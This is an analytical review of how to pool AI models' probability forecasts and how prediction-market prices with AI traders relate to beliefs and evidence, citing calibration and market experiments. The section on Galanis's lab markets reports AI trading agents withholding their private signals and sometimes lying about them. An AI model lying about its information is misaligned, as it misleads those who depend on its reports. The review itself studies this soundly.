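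These guarantees hold under three conditions. Each forecaster must report the correct expectation given what it knows, which for a yes/no event makes it calibrated. The pooler must know the prior. And the forecasters' information must have diminishing returns, meaning that if one forecaster's information became known to all, any group would predict another group's beliefs at least as well as before. In the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman restates the problem as one where an adversary chooses what the forecasters know, subject to this last condition.

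The formula also applies to quantities such as economic growth, so it can produce probabilities above 1. For example, if five forecasters average 0.90 on an event with a 0.30 base rate, the formula gives 1.22, which a user would have to cap at 1.

For two forecasts of 30% and a base rate of 10%, the rule gives 10 + 1.29 × 20, or about 36%. Even the limiting factor of 1.73 would give only 45%. Applying the 1.73 to log-odds instead lowers the forecast. The log-odds of 30% are −0.85, and multiplying them by 1.73 gives −1.47, or a probability of about 19%. Because the reference point for log-odds is 50%, this adjustment treats the two 30% forecasts as evidence against the event, although both models had found evidence for it.

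The five rate-cut forecasts from 0.55 to 0.90 show how much depends on the reference point and the overlap:

| Base rate of cuts | Same evidence: log-odds pool | Unknown overlap: average moved from the base rate by 1.53 | Separate evidence: Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.9997 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

If the bank cuts rates at 70% of its meetings, five forecasts centered on 70% add almost no information. If it cuts at only 30%, five such forecasts based on separate evidence would make a cut nearly certain, but the models could also have reached the same numbers from a single shared report.

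### Updating before or after pooling

The table gives the log-odds pool as the answer for shared evidence because pooling the models' forecasts and then updating on a new fact gives the same result as updating each model first and then pooling. Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(1/n). If all the models learn a fact with likelihood ratio L, each model's odds are multiplied by L. The geometric mean is also multiplied by L, because the nth root of Lⁿ is L.

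The two models that put an event at 0.2 and 0.8 have odds of 1/4 and 4. The geometric mean of these odds is 1, so the log-odds pool gives a probability of 0.5. A report that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't raises this to 0.80. If the models update on the report before pooling, their odds become 1 and 16, the geometric mean is 4, and the pool is again 0.80. The linear pool gave 0.80 when pooling came first and 0.72 when updating came first. Weighted log-odds pools also give the same result in either order, as long as the weights add up to 1.

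Extremizing can make the pooled forecast depend on whether a report is taken into account before or after pooling, even though the information is the same. Suppose a pooler multiplies the average log-odds by 1.73. If the two forecasts are pooled before the report, they still give 0.5, and updating on the report raises that to 0.80. If they are pooled after both models have read the report, they give 0.92, because the formula treats a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 as if the ratio were 11.

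The cure is to let the reference point move with the news. Write ℓ₀ for the log-odds at the reference point and ℓ for the models' average log-odds. A general formula for the pooled log-odds is then

ℓ₀ + d(ℓ − ℓ₀).

With d = 1 this is the log-odds pool, and with d = n it is the Bayesian rule for separate evidence. A fact that every model knows adds the same amount to ℓ and ℓ₀, so their difference doesn't change and the fact counts once for any value of d. So the right reference point is the probability given all the information the models share, which is the historical base rate only if they share no other information.

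### What each AI model adds

AI models have much else in common, since they learn from much the same text and often read the same search results. Suppose the bank has cut at 30% of its meetings, but two models both answer 60% without searching because they learned from the same commentary that the economy was slowing. Each then reads a different news article and moves to 70%. With the historical 30% as the reference point, the Bayesian rule gives 93%, but this counts the commentary twice. With 60% as the reference point, it gives 78%. Chu and Shen obtain the reference point in their experiments by asking for one extra forecast from the shared evidence alone, and a builder could do something similar by asking each model for a forecast before it searches.

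Asking one model several times with the same file adds no evidence. Satopää and colleagues criticize older theories in which every forecaster measures one true probability with random error. They write that this would require forecasters to apply the same procedures to the same data but make many small mistakes. That is implausible for people, but it describes five runs of one language model rather well. Two runs of one model can also differ through random sampling alone, which undermines Satopää and colleagues' own starting point that different forecasts must come from different information.

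A spread of answers can therefore come from agents finding different evidence or from random noise. In the search-based system that Alur and colleagues built, single answers typically fell about 7 percentage points from the system's expected answer. Suppose the ten-run averages vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the spread came entirely from calibrated agents finding different articles, the slope 1 + S/V, and so the best extremizing factor, would be about 1.07. If it were all random noise around a calibrated expected answer, the best factor would be about 0.99, which pulls the forecast slightly toward the base rate. When a much larger factor improves a pool of repeated runs, the likely reason is that the individual answers were under-confident, not that the runs had separate evidence.

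Testing whether models can combine evidence requires controlling what each model knows. Chu and Shen did this with an artificial problem in which every correct probability is known. A machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Three copies of a model each see a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. All three also see the result of one shared inspection, which is right 75% of the time in half of the cases and useless in the rest. If a useful inspection and all three sensors signal a fault, each copy should report 87.5%. Averaging the three reports also gives 87.5%. Multiplying their odds gives 99.7%, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing out the two extra counts gives the correct answer, 97.4%.

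Two versions of Qwen, whose weights can be downloaded, reported these probabilities exactly, and the Bayesian rule recovered the correct answer in all 32 combinations of readings. Chu and Shen scored the rules with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, where lower is better. The Bayesian rule scored 0.440 and the mean 0.514. The product without division, which overcounts the shared evidence, scored 0.560, worse than the mean, which does not combine the evidence at all.

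Another of their tasks shows the limit of any formula that works on probabilities. One copy knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which was delivered. If both connectors are equally common, each copy correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector it knows about. The two facts together determine whether the connectors match, but no formula can recover the answer from the two 50% reports. This breaks the diminishing-returns condition, since neither fact is informative without the other. In a harder version that added capacity and temperature requirements, the Bayesian rule got 44 of 60 cases right, and a model that received the facts themselves got all 60. Real forecasting questions can have the same structure. For example, one model might know that a merger needs a particular regulator's approval, and another that this regulator has just lost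 its quorum.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, using 250 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They collected up to 20 documents for each question and gave them to three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. In one arrangement, every copy read everything. In the other, all three read the same half of the documents and the other half was divided among them. The copies made forecasts, exchanged messages and forecast again, and the pool was the mean of their final forecasts. Splitting the documents gave a Brier score of 0.165, against 0.182 when every copy read everything. Always answering 23.2%, the share of these events that happened, would have scored 0.178, which is better than the pool with identical documents.

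However, the copies with identical documents also saw each other's probabilities, whereas the copies with split documents exchanged only arguments and the documents they cited. When Li and colleagues stopped the copies with identical documents from sharing probabilities, their score improved to 0.165 and the gap disappeared. So on these questions, much of the damage came from copies following each other's probabilities. On a second set of 231 questions, from a benchmark called FutureX, the copies with split documents still scored significantly better under the same restriction, 0.221 against 0.243. Separate evidence seems to help, but how much varies with the questions.

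The split produced disagreement that was more than noise. When Li and colleagues set the sampling randomness to zero, the copies kept 72% of their usual first-round disagreement, and the pool's accuracy didn't change. But in their final step, Li and colleagues moved the average toward 30% instead of extremizing it. They used the same kind of formula as Neyman and Roughgarden, with 30% as the reference point but factors below 1, multiplying the distance from 30% by 0.5 when the average is above 30% and by 0.8 when it is below. This improved the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.158 on the questions they used to choose the numbers, and from 0.221 to 0.201 on FutureX, which they had not used. The models were overconfident that events would happen, which violated the theorems' assumption that forecasters are calibrated. By the second round, the copies had also read each other's arguments and the documents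 they cited, which left less separate evidence for a formula to combine.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran a similar experiment with three different models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 202 Metaculus questions. They had a model condense the human forecasters' comments on each question into three separate pieces of information, then gave each forecasting model either one piece or all three. The models' log loss was 0.567 with none of the information, and having all three pieces lowered it by 0.038, with a standard error of 0.039. Because the information made little difference to the forecasts, the experiment can't show the models pooling evidence.

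When all three models had the same information, reading each other's forecasts and reasoning improved their forecasts slightly, lowering log loss by 0.020 (p = 0.017), though a simple correction for the four scenarios tested would raise that p-value to about 0.07. Three copies of one model gained nothing from the same exchange. Satopää and colleagues' framework allows for this result because it counts the information a forecaster uses, not all the information available to it, and two models can use different parts of the same text. But the models may instead have corrected each other's reasoning mistakes, in which case multiplying their odds as if each had brought new evidence would make the pool overconfident.

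## What the price in a market of AI traders measures

Every formula for combining evidence requires someone to know how much the models' information overlaps. A market seems to avoid this problem because the models trade with each other and the builder only reads the price. The usual contract pays $1 if the bank cuts its rate and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks a cut is 80% likely expects to profit by buying at 70 cents. One who thinks it is 60% likely expects to profit by spending 30 cents on the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no cut. When the two sides balance at 70 cents, people read the price as a 70% probability.

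The price also depends on how much money the traders have, how much risk they tolerate and sometimes who trades last. With the same beliefs of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90, the five rate-cut models can produce a price of 0.60, 0.70 or 0.90.

### How money and risk enter the price

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) derives the price for traders who have fixed budgets, care only about expected profit and are each too small to move the market. Each trader spends its whole budget on the contract it thinks is underpriced. At a price of π, a dollar buys 1/π "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − π) "no" contracts. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract, so if a share s of the money is spent on "yes", then s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π), which gives s = π. A price of 0.70 therefore means that 70% of the money belongs to traders who think the probability is above 0.70.

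A price of 0.70 only loosely constrains the traders' average belief. If 70% of them put the probability barely above 0.70 and the rest think the event impossible, the average is about 0.49. If 70% are certain of the event and the rest put the probability barely below 0.70, the average is about 0.91. In general, at a price of π, the average lies between π² and 2π − π². Manski notes that this range narrows near 0 and 1, but near 0 it stays wide relative to the price. A price of 0.05 allows an average belief anywhere from 0.0025 to nearly 0.10.

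If the five rate-cut models trade this way with equal budgets, the price settles at 0.60, because exactly three fifths of the money belongs to models that put the chance of a cut above 0.60. The average belief of the five models is 0.70. Manski adds that the price need not change when traders learn from it, as long as no trader's belief moves from one side of the price to the other. If each model moved halfway toward 0.60, the average belief would fall to 0.65 and the price would stay at 0.60.

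Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's argument "something of a red herring", because advocates of prediction markets claim that the price predicts the event well, not that it equals the mean belief. This is a fair defense of markets with a good forecasting record, but it is weaker for a new market of AI traders, which has no record yet.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with traders who avoid staking everything. They gave them logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth would please them as much as halving it would hurt. A trader with wealth y and belief q who buys x contracts at price π ends up with y + x(1 − π) if the event happens and y − xπ if it doesn't. The trader chooses x to maximize

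q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ).

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)).

Traders with a positive x buy and those with a negative x sell. Purchases must equal sales, so the x's add up to zero. Everyone has the same denominator, which leaves Σ y(q − π) = 0, or

π = Σ yq / Σ y.

The price is the average of the models' beliefs weighted by wealth, so it depends on how much money each model has, much as a pool's forecast depends on which models are included. When the five models have equal wealth, the price is 0.70, the same as the linear pool. If the model that believes 0.90 has twice as much money as each of the others, the price is 0.73, the same as if a pool had counted that model twice.

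Traders' wealth changes with outcomes, whereas a fixed roster does not. Substituting x into a trader's final wealth shows that the starting amount is multiplied by q/π if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − π) if it doesn't. After a cut, the model that believed 0.90 has 1.29 times its original money and the one that believed 0.55 has 0.79 times. If all five models repeated their forecasts for the next meeting, the price would be 0.72. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that if accurate traders grow richer in the long run, the wealth-weighted average may predict better than an unweighted one.

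For other attitudes to risk, they calculated how far the price would be from the mean belief. When beliefs were spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the gap was typically under one point, though larger for Manski's traders. It grew as beliefs spread out and was widest at prices near 0 and 1. They also fitted distributions of beliefs to data from the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55 and polls found that 62% of people thought he was the more likely winner. Every distribution they fitted had a mean close to 0.55.

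Wolfers and Zitzewitz were describing people, and nobody sets a person's attitude to risk in advance, but an AI trader's depends partly on its instructions. An agent that follows instructions to maximize expected profit from a fixed budget behaves like one of Manski's traders, and one that maximizes the logarithm of its wealth behaves like one of Wolfers and Zitzewitz's. So whoever writes the prompt influences how the price relates to the traders' beliefs.

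### When the price is the last trader's belief

Both theories assume a crowd. With only three or five traders, there may be nobody to take the other side of a trade. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule solves this with an automatic market maker, a program that will always trade at a price given by a formula:

p = e^(ηY) / (e^(ηY) + e^(ηN)).

Here Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders hold, and η sets how fast the price moves. The log-odds of the price equal η(Y − N), so each "yes" share that someone buys adds η to the log-odds. If η is 0.01, a trader has to buy about 85 "yes" shares to move the price from 0.50 to 0.70.

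A trader with enough money gains by buying as long as the next share costs less than the probability they assign to the event, so they stop when the price equals that probability. Moving the price from p₀ to p earns (1/η) ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and (1/η) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. For a trader who assigns probability q, the expected profit is highest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q. This doesn't depend on the starting price p₀, so earlier trades don't change the price at which a trader with a given q stops.

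If the five models trade in turn and ignore each other, each one moves the price to its own belief. The final price is therefore the last trader's forecast, 0.90 in one order and 0.55 in another, and the other four forecasts have no effect on it.

### Reading evidence from other traders' moves

However, the last trader can take the earlier trades into account. A model that finds the price at 0.90 can infer what the previous trader must have known to push it there, and combine that with its own information. On this reading, the final price is both the last trader's belief and the probability given everyone's evidence. The reading goes back to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people.

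Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that this happens when a contract is separable, meaning that the traders can never all agree on a price while the contract's true value is still in doubt. Whenever the price is uninformative, at least one trader has information that suggests the contract is underpriced or overpriced, and can profit by moving the price. The theorem covers any starting price and both patient and impatient traders, but it assumes that the traders are perfectly rational.

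In Chu and Shen's connector problem, two copies of a model each hold half of the answer and report 50%. This problem fails the condition. Neither copy has a reason to trade at a price of 0.50, so the price never moves.

Human traders pool their information only partially, even in simpler cases. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites a review of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what individual traders knew privately.

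### Three AI traders with private signals

Galanis tested whether AI models can do this kind of reasoning. Three agents traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds under the logarithmic scoring rule. They traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a threshold, which depended on three yes/no signals, such as whether sales in one country would be high. Each signal was equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Each agent knew the rules but saw only some of the signals, and their combined information always settled the answer. All the contracts were separable, so perfectly rational traders should have brought the price to 0 or 1 in every setting.

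In the three easier settings, each agent saw one signal. In the easy setting, the contract paid if at least two signals were "yes", and all three were "yes". The first agent should set the price at 0.75. The second can infer from this that the first saw a "yes", add its own "yes" and move the price to 1. In the medium and hard settings, the contract paid only if all three signals were "yes". In the medium setting, the third agent's signal was "no", so it knew the contract would not pay, whatever the others had seen. In the hard setting, all three signals were "yes", so the third agent had to work out the other two from the prices.

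The hardest setting was a version of the "dirty faces" logic puzzle. Each agent saw the other two agents' signals but not its own, and the contract paid only if exactly two signals were "yes". All three were "yes", so the contract was worthless. The first agent sees two "yes" signals, can't tell whether there are two or three, and sets the price at 0.50. It would have set the price at 0 if it had seen two "no" signals, so everyone can rule out that the second and third agents' signals are both "no". The second agent also leaves the price at 0.50. If the third agent's signal had been "no", the second agent would have known that its own was "yes" and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third agent can therefore infer that its own signal is "yes", and should drop the price to 0.

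Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, in twelve teams. Because the signals' probabilities are known, one can also calculate what pooling formulas would give for the same cases. The table shows the probability that each method assigned to the correct answer. The linear pool and the Bayesian rule for separate evidence use the beliefs that each agent's own signals support.

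| Setting | Linear pool | Bayesian rule | Median market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | 0.96 | almost 1 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 1 | almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The median market did at least as well as either formula in every setting. In the hardest setting, the Bayesian rule moves the forecast in the wrong direction because the agents' signals overlap, while the market's final price was what it would have been if no agent had drawn any inference.

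The medians make the markets look more accurate than they were, though. A minority of markets ended with a price near 1 for a worthless contract or near 0 for a winning one, and in the hardest setting the average squared error reached 0.43, compared with 0.25 for a price fixed at 0.50. The result in the hard setting is also partly luck. The weaker teams' prices drifted toward 0.75 in both the hard and the hardest settings, although the contract was worth 1 in the hard setting and 0 in the hardest, which suggests that these teams were trading noisily rather than working out the answer.

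Agents could post public comments in half of the markets, but this made no detectable difference to accuracy. If each agent had posted its signals, the answer would have been obvious in every setting. The agents' public messages averaged 40 words and their private notes about 84, and a model used to judge the messages flagged agents withholding signals and sometimes lying about them. A market rewards traders for knowing what others don't, so this secrecy is a drawback of the method. A builder who controls all the agents could avoid it by having them share their facts directly.

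### The April rerun

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. He counted a market as successful if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth. The new teams succeeded in 81% of easy markets, 100% of medium ones, 51% of hard ones and 17% of the hardest, compared with 66%, 87%, 44% and 22% for the four most capable January teams.

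The drop from 22% to 17% in the hardest setting could easily be chance, but it shows no sign of improvement. The markets did fail differently in April. Across all the January teams, 30% of the hardest markets ended confidently wrong, with a price more than 0.9 from the truth, and 38% ended near 0.50. In April, 10% were confidently wrong and 66% ended near 0.50. Someone using the price to make a decision is better off with 0.50 than with a confident error, but still learns nothing about the company.

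These results are hard to explain if the price is an average of private beliefs. In the hard setting, each agent's own signal supports a belief of only 0.25, so any average of the three is also 0.25, yet the price came near 1 in half of the April markets. The agents must have been inferring something from earlier trades. The medium setting is weaker evidence than its perfect score suggests, because the third agent always traded last and its own signal was enough to determine the answer. The price would also have gone to 0 if it reflected only the last trader's opinion.

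The results support the evidence view only under a condition. The price combines the agents' information when each of them has to reason only a step or two about what the others know, which is also about as far as most people get in similar experiments. When more steps are needed, the price can fail to combine that information even though the contract meets the theorem's condition, because the theorem also assumes perfectly rational agents, and these agents aren't. Newer models may reason further. But a user who sees a price of 0.50 can't tell whether the evidence is balanced or the traders failed to work out what it implies, and doesn't know in advance how much reasoning a real question requires.

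### AI agents on Kalshi and Polymarket

Language models now trade in public markets as well as laboratory ones. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a large US exchange for event contracts. The models could search the web and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16% and 31% over the 57 days from January 12, 2026. On Polymarket, a rival exchange where they could choose among all the markets, they lost 1.1% on average over a shorter period.

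A trader profits only by being right where the price is wrong, so these losses show that the models' disagreements with the market were generally not worth acting on after trading costs. Their stakes were also too small to move prices, so the experiment tests the models' judgment against the market's but doesn't show how prices behave when AI models set them. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's theory, a model that loses a quarter of its money also loses roughly a quarter of its influence on the price.

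By the same logic, successful systems gain influence over time. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders with losing systems have less reason to talk, so the story doesn't show what a typical AI trader earns. But a few accounts like that could affect prices more than many small losing ones.

Automated accounts are much easier to count than to trace to whatever runs them. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) examined all 2.3 million wallets that traded on Polymarket between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, classed a wallet as a machine if it placed orders in every hour of at least one day and its typical gap between orders that month was under a minute. These machines were only 0.5% of wallets, but they placed 63% of the trades and accounted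 for 28% of the money. In August, 49% of the money changed hands in trades with a machine on at least one side. By contrast, Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user placed 46 trades over ten active days in six weeks of May and June 2026, with an average trade worth $6.50.

Much of this automated trading involves no opinion about the event. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, used a looser definition that counted any account averaging 50 trades per active day or making 1,000 trades in total. They found that these accounts had made $131 million on Polymarket since the start of 2025. But Joshua Della Vedova, the researcher whose definition they borrowed, found that the bots' advantage came from trading earlier and at better prices. Ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often and still lost money.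 Bitquery applied its stricter test to markets that opened and settled within nine days in August, and found the bots slightly behind even before fees. The two analyses disagree about who profits, but neither suggests that the bots are better forecasters.

Some AI agents only carry out a person's plan. Since September 2026, customers of the investing app Public have been able to have an AI agent trade Kalshi contracts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The agent turns a request into fixed rules, which the customer must approve before any trade. A purchase triggered by such a rule still expresses the customer's view. It is less clear that trades by Polystrat express its user's view. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes Polystrat as an autonomous agent that trades on Polymarket around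 the clock for its user.

Whether a price still reflects human opinion therefore depends on the market. In Polymarket contracts with less than 15 minutes to run, traders that Bitquery classified as machines accounted for 55% of the money, so the price probably reflects automatic reactions to incoming data more than anyone's judgment. In contracts with more than a week to run, such as one on next month's rate decision, their share was 16%. Some of the other 84% may also come from machines, because a language model that trades every 15 to 45 minutes, as Zhang and colleagues' did, would be too slow for Bitquery's test to detect.

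A group's share of the money is also an imperfect guide to whether it sets the price. A working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, reported in the Jerusalem Post, found that about 3% of Polymarket's traders accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer between 2023 and 2025. So the price was already closer to the judgment of a small, well-informed group than to the average opinion of the public. If AI systems join that group, they could come to set prices while most accounts still belong to people trading a few dollars at a time. None of these counts separates language models from simpler programs, so they can't show how far this has gone. A researcher who uses a 2026 market price to represent human judgment in a comparison with AI may be using a price that AI traders helped to set.

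## The view that the pool is a raw signal to be calibrated against outcomes

A calibrated market price can be useful even if nobody knows whose opinion it represents, and the same is true of any pooled forecast. This view treats the models' forecasts as instrument readings, so someone can adjust the raw 0.70 for the rate cut to 0.80 after checking it against past outcomes. The adjustment doesn't require anyone to believe 0.80, or the models to have beliefs at all.

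The target is therefore the share of events that happened among all questions on which the models gave the same combination of forecasts. This share can rarely be counted directly, because the same five models will have given exactly 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90 on hardly any past questions. Builders instead fit a formula with a few adjustable numbers to the questions they have, and assume that it also holds for combinations they haven't seen.

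### Formulas fitted to outcomes

The usual way to correct a single number is Platt scaling. If p is the raw pool and q is the corrected probability, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

The slope a stretches or compresses the forecasts, and the intercept b moves all of them up or down. A raw 0.70 becomes 0.81 if a is 1.73 and b is 0. It becomes 0.60 if a is 0.5 and b is 0, and 0.59 if a is 1 and b is −0.5. Builders usually choose the a and b that would have given the lowest log loss on past questions.

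The evidence view led to a formula of the same form. Multiplying the average log-odds' distance from a reference point ℓ₀ by d is Platt scaling with a = d and b = (1 − d)ℓ₀. On the evidence view, a and b depend on what the forecasters all know and how much the rest of their information overlaps. Calibration instead fits them to past outcomes, so a slope above 1 may reflect separate evidence, underconfident models or something nobody has identified.

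A builder can also pool and correct the forecasts in one step by fitting a weight for each model. Peng and colleagues do this with two formulas. Their learned linear pool is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, capped at 1. Their learned log-odds pool takes a similar weighted sum of the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The weights can't be negative, but they need not add up to 1.

### Correcting a search-based system

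Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the mean of their system's ten forecasts on ForecastBench questions from July 2024. The uncorrected mean had a Brier score of 0.1140. A fixed slope of √3, about 1.73, with no intercept lowered it to 0.1076. Fitting the formula to the other questions in the same set gave a slightly lower score, 0.1071. Fitting it to a separate forecasting benchmark gave 0.1104, about half as large an improvement as fitting within the set. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising step curve, lowered the score by 0.0043 when fitted within the set but by only 0.0006 when fitted to the other benchmark.

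The slope was taken from Neyman and Roughgarden's work to avoid tuning it on the questions being scored. But their guarantee doesn't cover log-odds, so the score is the only support for the slope. On the calibration view, this is no objection, because only the score counts. The best slope for these questions was 2.27.

The correction also changes how the system compares with people. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 on the same questions, better than the system's uncorrected mean but worse than its corrected forecast. The corrected forecast's lead could be chance (p = 0.15).

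Stretching helps only if the forecasts are too cautious. If eight in ten events forecast at 0.70 happen, moving the forecast to 0.81 improves the average score from 0.170 to 0.160. If seven in ten happen, the same move worsens it from 0.210 to 0.222. Alur and colleagues found the largest gains among forecasts of 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8. They attribute the caution to hedging, which they think probably comes from training on human feedback. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 model considered whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. It lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely surprises. Any single answer is weaker evidence of hedging than the improvement over the whole set, and this one is weakened further because the month included the Paris Olympics, where swimmers often break records.

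Unlike these formulas, the system's supervisor agent searches again where the ten forecasts disagree, which improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125. It rates its confidence in its updated forecast as high, medium or low, and the system uses the update only if the rating is high. Otherwise, the system keeps the plain mean. On the calibration view, the supervisor's answer is another raw signal, and the system applies Platt scaling to it as well. The complete system scored 0.1076, the same score that Alur and colleagues list for the fixed slope, so it is unclear whether the supervisor contributed.

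The supervisor's benefit has not been easy to reproduce. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gave a similar supervisor the reasoning from every run, but not the probabilities, and let it search. In preliminary tests on ForecastBench, this supervisor did worse than the plain mean.

### Fifteen models and the score for always saying 50%

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested learned pools on models that could not search. Fifteen models, from small ones that run on a local computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave probabilities for 254 events from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Only 94 of the events were clean, meaning they resolved after every model's training data ended. Of these, 44 happened.

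Douven fitted two learned pools, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to 160 older questions and scored them on the 94 clean ones. The regression sets the log-odds of the event to b + w₁p₁ + … + w₁₅p₁₅ and allows negative weights. The ranking column below gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

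| Method | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |

The plain mean did much worse than always answering 50%, which would have improved on it by 0.063. The regression improved on it by 0.072, so shrinking every forecast all the way to 50% would have achieved seven eighths of the regression's gain. The remaining 0.009 is small for 94 questions. If the regression's forecasts were typically 10 points from 50%, chance alone would shift its lead over always answering 50% by about 0.01.

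The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, which shrinkage toward 50% would also produce. Moving a mean forecast of 0.80 to 0.50 raises the Brier score (where lower is better) by 0.21 if the event happens and lowers it by 0.39 if it doesn't. If a pool's confident forecasts are right only half the time, moving them to 50% therefore improves its average score, even though it worsens the score on half the questions.

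A program that searched for simple formulas imitating the neural network found one that uses only two models. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability as if it were log-odds. Because the difference is always between −1 and 1, the result is always between 0.27 and 0.73. The formula scored 0.243 on the clean questions. Douven takes this to suggest that a few models with complementary errors supply most of the benefit, but a formula that can't give extreme forecasts would also do well here through shrinkage toward 0.5 alone. The network it imitated had also trained on about half of the clean questions.

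Shrinkage can't explain the better ranking, though. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps forecasts in the same order, so it could not have improved the mean's ranking, which was no better than guessing. The regression's 0.633 is about two standard errors above 0.5. To reach it, the regression had to weight the models differently, and it gave nine of the fifteen negative weights, so the pooled forecast fell when one of those nine raised its forecast.

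Negative weights make no sense in an average of beliefs, but they can be useful in calibration, just as a gauge that reliably reads high when the pressure is low can still be used to measure pressure. They can also appear by accident when a regression assigns weights to nearly identical inputs, and 160 questions are few for estimating fifteen weights. Douven found that models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative (a rank correlation of 0.48), while more accurate models did not (−0.08). With only fifteen models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

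### When the models have seen the answers

Contamination is a particular danger for this view, because recalibration depends on past outcomes and the models may already have read about them. On Douven's original 208 questions, the mean of the ten cloud models, which companies run on their own servers, scored 0.254. The mean of the five local models scored 0.345, or 35.8% worse. On the 94 clean questions, the gap shrank to 8.9%, with scores of 0.312 and 0.340. The local models did about equally well on both sets, but the cloud models did much worse on the clean one, as one would expect if the cloud models had known some of the answers.

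Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, but for only 44% of those that resolved later. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second among the fifteen models on the original questions and ninth on the clean ones, though a ranking based on 94 questions is unreliable.

If Platt scaling is fitted to contaminated questions, whose answers the model may have seen in training, the model's forecasts may seem to need pushing toward 0% or 100%. On new questions, the same model's forecasts could need pulling toward 50%. Douven's learned pools had this problem, since all 160 fitting questions resolved before September 2025. The pools still beat the plain mean, but only the regression beat a constant 50%.

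### Pairs of weaker models

Peng and colleagues had far more questions. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group they set aside the strongest model and fitted weights for every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. With the learned linear pool, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups.

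Peng and colleagues fitted the weights on one half of the questions and scored the pairs on the other half, so the weights did not depend on the test answers. But they also used the test half to identify the strongest model and the winning pairs, and they call the comparison retrospective. It shows that a good pair existed in 11 groups, but not that anyone could have picked it beforehand. Choosing the strongest model this way also inflates its score, but a group has about 70 pairs on average and only 7 to 18 single models, so there are more chances for a pair to score well by luck. Across all pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest model when the weights were learned, and 6% did when the weights were equal. These figures better indicate what a builder could expect from a pair chosen without the test answers.

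Some of the gain comes from fitted weights that add up to less than 1. Such weights lower every forecast, which helps if the models overestimate how often events happen. In one group, the best pair combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a weight of 0.45, and Mistral Large, with a weight of 0.23. If both models forecast 70%, this pool returns 48%, and it can never go above 68%. It scored 0.152, against 0.180 for the strongest single model, Claude 3 Opus. Peng and colleagues' log-odds pool has no intercept, so weights like these can only pull its forecasts toward 50%. That may be why the linear pool beat it on all 28 pairs in this group. In groups of newer models, the best pairs' weights add up to about 1.

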